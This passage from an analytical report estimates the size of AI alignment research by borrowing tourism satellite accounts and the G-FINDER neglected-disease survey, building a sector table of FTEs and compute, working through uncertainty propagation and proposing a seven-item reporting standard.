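(12 × 10) / (12 × 10 + 88 × 16) ≈ 7.9%

Any real gap would probably vary between models and kinds of task, so no single correction factor would work. A company could test each new model on matched tasks under both descriptions and publish the result next to its compute figures.

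## Combining the measures into one estimate

Alignment research, like tourism, cuts across the categories that statisticians normally use. Hotels, airlines and restaurants serve both tourists and other customers, so no single industry's figures show how big tourism is. If a town's restaurants take in $100 million a year and a fifth of that comes from visitors, $20 million counts as tourism.

### Satellite accounts

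Statisticians gather these pieces in a satellite account, a set of tables linked to the national accounts (the system behind GDP) but separate from them. The latest international standard has dropped that name, as the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Thematic accounts* explains, and distinguishes two kinds of account. According to the United Nations' *Thematic and Extended Accounts* (2025), a thematic account splits up and rearranges what the national accounts already contain. An extended account adds things they leave out, such as unpaid housework, and statisticians have to estimate the value of these additions.

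A satellite account of alignment research would be mostly thematic, because national accounts already include R&D. *Developing thematic satellite accounts*, an OECD working paper, uses transport as its example. When a supermarket runs its own lorries, the standard tables count that transport work under retail. Similarly, an AI company's alignment research is included in its total research spending and not shown separately. Free access to an unreleased model has no price, so it would belong in an extended account.

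The United Nations recommends defining the activity, then splitting the standard industries to isolate it, and then adding physical measures to the monetary ones. For alignment, the physical measures are FTEs and chip-hours. The resulting account remains linked to the standard totals, which limits exaggeration. Alignment's part of a company's research can't exceed the company's research budget, just as tourism's part of restaurant sales can't exceed what restaurants sell.

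### The G-FINDER survey

*G-FINDER*, from global health, is a working example of a yearly survey of a field that official statistics don't report separately. Policy Cures Research (now Impact Global Health) has used it to track spending on new drugs, vaccines and other products for neglected diseases since 2008. Coefficient Giving, under its former name, has given the organisation core funding.

An advisory committee decides what the survey counts. Policy Cures Research's *Neglected Disease R&D Scope* (2023) lists three criteria: the disease mainly affects people in poorer countries, it needs new products, and the market is too small to attract private research. The last criterion resembles the narrow definition of alignment research, which covers only projects that would not have gone ahead without their alignment aim. For diseases that also have a profitable market, the survey adds conditions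 for some products to pick out research aimed at poorer countries.

Funders, intermediaries and product developers report each grant they paid or received that year, but not money they have promised and not yet paid. Companies don't work through grants, so they report the number of staff on these projects, their salaries and the direct costs. For some very large funders, such as the US National Institutes of Health, the survey team collects the data from public databases.

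To remove double counting, software matches what funders say they paid with what recipients say they received. Staff then review the grants by hand and contact both sides about any discrepancy. They also compare cost per FTE across companies and query figures outside the expected range.

The survey doesn't split a grant that the funder can't assign to one disease. It lists general support for organisations that work on several diseases on a separate line, and any other such grant under "unspecified", which is typically less than 3 percent of the total. An alignment survey could do the same with a general grant to a group that does both research and advocacy, though its unspecified line would probably be much larger.

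Some organisations don't reply to surveys, and others join later, so the total can change even when the amount of research hasn't. Impact Global Health's *Smart Decisions* (2025) reports that spending on neglected disease research was $4.17 billion in 2023, down $29 million from 2022. Among organisations that took part in both years, spending fell by about $70 million, so changes in participation offset more than half of the fall. Stephen McAleese's estimates of the AI safety workforce need the same correction, because his second search was more thorough.

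Impact Global Health also adjusts for inflation, which turned a rise of almost 4 percent in 2023 into a slight fall. It uses consumer prices, which would be a poor guide for alignment research because pay at AI companies has risen much faster and the price of a given amount of computing has fallen.

G-FINDER protects companies by publishing only pooled figures, one for multinational drug companies and one for smaller firms. This works less well for alignment, because a few AI companies do so much of the research.

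### Filling the table

Until such a survey exists, an estimate has to use the figures already available. The formula for each sector is:

alignment research = R × s × w

R is the sector's total research, s is the share that goes to safety, and w is the amount of alignment research to count for each unit of safety research. The weight w is below 1 if some safety work is about other topics, such as misuse. It can be above 1 if the safety share leaves out mixed-purpose work, as Anthropic's does.

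**Companies.** *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* puts the number of researchers at the top AI companies at very roughly 5,000. The only published safety share is Anthropic's 6 percent of R&D compute, which EconoTimes reported. Suppose that three-quarters of this safety work is alignment, that another 10 percent of all research has alignment as a secondary aim, and that such mixed-purpose work counts at 40 percent, a common rate in climate aid. The narrow, middle and broad weights are then 0.75, 1.42 and 2.42. If every company resembles Anthropic and staff time divides as compute does, the narrow figure is:

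5,000 × 0.06 × 0.75 = 225 FTEs

The middle figure is 425 and the broad figure is 725. McAleese found 90 safety FTEs at four of these companies, while the first two terms give 300. His focus on dedicated teams probably explains some of the gap, but other companies may also devote a smaller share to safety than Anthropic does.

**Universities.** Roytburg and Miller's network had 4,564 authors with at least two papers on AI safety or ethics. If they spent an average of a tenth of their time on safety, and 60 percent of that was alignment, as the topics in *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* suggest, the total would be about 270 FTEs. This broad figure may be too high, since some of these authors work for companies. The narrow figure is the 130 FTEs that McAleese counted in university groups that specialise in safety. Adding 40 percent of the difference to the narrow figure gives a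 middle figure of about 190.

**Government.** McAleese counted 50 technical FTEs at the UK's AI Security Institute, but it is unknown how many of them do alignment research, or how many government staff do in other countries.

**Non-profits.** McAleese's other technical organisations have about 340 FTEs, excluding a duplicate entry. About 260 of these are outside evaluations, security and forecasting. If the other 80 or so have alignment as a secondary aim, the middle figure is about 290. This row includes small companies such as Goodfire, which the OECD would classify as part of the business sector.

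In the table, "measured" would mean that somebody had counted the research from records under a stated definition of alignment. "Inferred" means that the figure comes from other data plus assumptions. Where a cell has three figures, they are narrow, middle and broad:

| Who does the research | FTEs | Spending | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | 225 / 425 / 725 (inferred) | Unknown. Anthropic's compute alone: $185m / $350m / $595m (inferred) | Unknown. Anthropic alone: 22,500 / 42,500 / 72,500 H100-equivalents (inferred) |
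| Universities | 130 / 190 / 270 (inferred) | Unknown | Unknown |
| Government | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Non-profits and small companies | 260 / 290 / 340 (inferred) | Unknown | Unknown |

The staff figures are for 2025. The Anthropic figures apply the safety share from July 2026 to Epoch AI's estimates for 2025, which were $4.1 billion of research compute for the year and the equivalent of at least a million H100 chips at year-end. The chip figures also assume that half the chips were used for R&D.

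No cell is measured. Anthropic's 6 percent comes closest, but it covers safety, and only at one company for eight days.

The three rows with staff figures add up to roughly 600 FTEs under the narrow definition, 900 under the middle one and 1,300 under the broad one. These sums leave out the government row, which is unknown. Including everyone McAleese counted at the AI Security Institute would add at most 50 but would still leave out other governments. Benjamin Todd judges that thousands of people work on misalignment, which is more than any of the three sums, though many of those people may work on it part-time.

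Most of the spending column is unknown because the available amounts come from funders. The £27 million in the UK's Alignment Project, for example, belongs in the rows of the organisations that spend it, not in the government row.

The columns also can't be added together, because spending already includes compute and pay. There is also no obvious way to convert between people and chips, since each makes the other more useful. Tadepalli says compute without researchers "has nothing worth running".

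### How uncertainty builds up

Every figure in the table is a product of uncertain numbers. For example, the total number of company researchers might be uncertain by a factor of 1.5, meaning the true number is probably between two-thirds of the estimate and 1.5 times it. The safety share might be uncertain by a factor of 2, and the narrow weight by a factor of 1.3.

If all three were wrong in the same direction by those amounts, the result would be off by a factor of 3.9 (1.5 × 2 × 1.3). But if the errors are independent, they will often partly offset each other. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and the squares of independent errors add:

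ln F = √((ln 1.5)² + (ln 2)² + (ln 1.3)²) ≈ 0.84

The combined factor F is therefore about 2.3, and the narrow figure of 225 FTEs becomes a range of roughly 100 to 520.

The largest uncertainty dominates the total because each uncertainty is squared. Learning the exact number of company researchers would reduce the combined factor only from 2.3 to 2.1, while learning the exact safety share would reduce it to 1.6.

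Adding up many organisations also reduces uncertainty, but only if their errors are independent. Suppose an estimate covers ten organisations of equal size, and each figure has an independent error of about 30 percent. Some figures will be too high and others too low, so the error in the total is about 9 percent (30 / √10).

Adding more organisations doesn't reduce an error in a shared definition. If the definition wrongly includes a type of work that makes up 30 percent of every organisation's figure, 30 percent of the total is wrongly included too. Interpretability is the most likely cause of such an error, because it is the largest topic in both recent counts of safety papers and appears in the company, university and non-profit rows. Somebody who considers most of it capabilities research would reduce all three rows.

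Shared data causes the same problem. The non-profit figures and the narrow university figure both come from McAleese's list. If he tends to guess low, both rows will be too low.

A definition may also deliberately favor one category. Westover and Sheffield note that a regulator could set a simple and robust limit by classifying all work at AI companies as capabilities. They reject this because it would leave companies no compute for improving safety. Their own definition still leans toward classifying work as capabilities, so using it to measure alignment research would make every company's figure too low. It is therefore better to publish narrow, middle and broad figures, each with its own error range, than to combine them into one very wide range. The figures differ because they use different definitions, and more data won't remove those differences.

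### Checking money against people

Multiplying the number of people by the cost of employing them gives a rough check on the funding figures. Excluding the AI companies and the main government institutes, McAleese's 2025 lists contain about 850 technical and non-technical FTEs. If each costs $300,000 a year including overheads, the total is about $255 million a year.

The funding that Manifund lists for 2025 totals $566 million, more than twice as much. Timing explains some of that gap. If Coefficient Giving's awards each pay for two years of work, its 2024 and 2025 awards supported about $260 million of work in 2025, not the $351 million it awarded that year. This adjustment lowers the funding total to about $475 million and leaves a gap of $220 million.

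At $300,000 each, another 730 FTEs would close that gap. Some of those people probably exist, since McAleese's lists are incomplete. But funders also pay for courses, events and compute, the same grant can appear under two funders, and new organisations keep some of their money for later. So the gap is weak evidence that the workforce is larger than McAleese's count. The check is also less reliable because universities pay many of their staff from general funds.

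At an AI company, a cost per researcher leaves out most of the spending, which goes to compute. Hale puts Anthropic's cost per employee at $1.2 million a year, so the 40 safety staff on McAleese's list would cost $48 million. But 6 percent of $4.1 billion in compute spending is $246 million, about five times as much.

That comes to about $6 million of compute for each of the 40 people, a figure that G-FINDER's staff would query. Safety's share of compute may have been lower in 2025 than in July 2026. Many more than 40 people probably also used this compute, which would mean that McAleese's list misses much of the safety research at Anthropic. A survey like G-FINDER could resolve this by asking companies for staff numbers and chip-hours for the same projects.

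### Which unknown matters most

The middle figure for companies comes from this calculation:

5,000 × (0.75 × 6% + 0.4 × 10%) = 425 FTEs

Changing one number at a time shows how much each one matters:

| Unknown | Value used | Range tried | Resulting FTEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed-purpose share of all research | 10% | 3% to 30% | 285 to 825 |
| Researchers at the top companies | 5,000 | 3,300 to 7,500 | 280 to 640 |
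| Safety's share of all research | 6% | 3% to 12% | 310 to 650 |
| Rate for counting mixed-purpose work | 40% | 20% to 50% | 325 to 475 |
| Part of safety work that is alignment | 75% | 58% to 98% | 370 to 490 |

The mixed-purpose share affects the result most. It has an even larger effect on the broad figure, which would range from 375 to 1,725. The ranges are judgements, and the one for mixed-purpose work is wide because no company has published its share. Anthropic already had to decide how to label such work when it calculated its 6 percent figure, so it could probably narrow this range by publishing its mixed-purpose share.

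The narrow figure depends most on the safety share and not at all on the mixed-purpose share. The compute column is also missing most of the recent safety shares. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes estimates of the computing power that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI use for research and for running their models. Outsiders therefore have an estimate of R for all five companies, but a recent safety share for only one.

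The missing shares could be worth a lot of money. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. If half of that goes to R&D, each percentage point of R&D compute is worth $250 million, about the estimated yearly cost of all 850 people outside the AI companies and government institutes.

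### A reporting standard

Much of the work in combining these figures is finding out what each one covers. Anyone who publishes a figure for alignment research could prevent this by stating seven things:

1. **Definition.** Say what counts as alignment, with examples on both sides of the line. Westover and Sheffield suggest a good test for a definition: experts should mostly agree on how it classifies a project, even if they disagree about how useful the project is.
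2. **Period.** Give the dates, and preferably cover at least a quarter. Anthropic expects its own numbers to shift if AI companies coordinate to slow down.
3. **Total.** Say what any percentage is a share of, and give the absolute amount if possible.
4. **Counting rule.** Say whether the figure counts people or FTEs, awards or spending, chip-hours or converted units, and how it avoids counting the same work twice.
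5. **Mixed-purpose work.** Report it separately, so that readers can choose their own rate.
6. **Error range.** Include errors in classification as well as chance variation, and say how much of the research nobody has classified.
7. **Checking.** Name whoever checked the figure and what they had access to. Dean and Larsen would also have the company list any discrepancies that its auditor couldn't resolve.

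Two news reports on Anthropic's figures disagree about what 12 percent is a share of. Soni's report gives it as safety's share of the research that AI agents carried out, while EconoTimes gives it as the share of all R&D compute that went to AI-driven research. An estimate of how much safety research AI agents do would depend on which one is right.

The two most widely used figures meet only part of the standard:

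| Item | Anthropic's 6 percent | McAleese's 1,100 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Safety, using best-effort labels | Technical and non-technical AI safety |
| Period | 13 to 20 July 2026 | 2025 |
| Total | The company's AI R&D compute | None |
| Counting rule | Share of compute | Estimated FTEs at listed organisations |
| Mixed-purpose work | Mostly left out; amount unpublished | Left out unless a listed organisation does it |
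| Error range | None, but the company calls the figure conservative | None |
| Checking | Outside evaluators planned | Readers' comments |

Anthropic plans to use evaluators from several organisations, and Mowshowitz reads the company's share-offering filing as a sign that it will do so regardless of what its competitors do. If these evaluators checked the labels on mixed-purpose projects, they could supply the number that most affects the middle and broad estimates.
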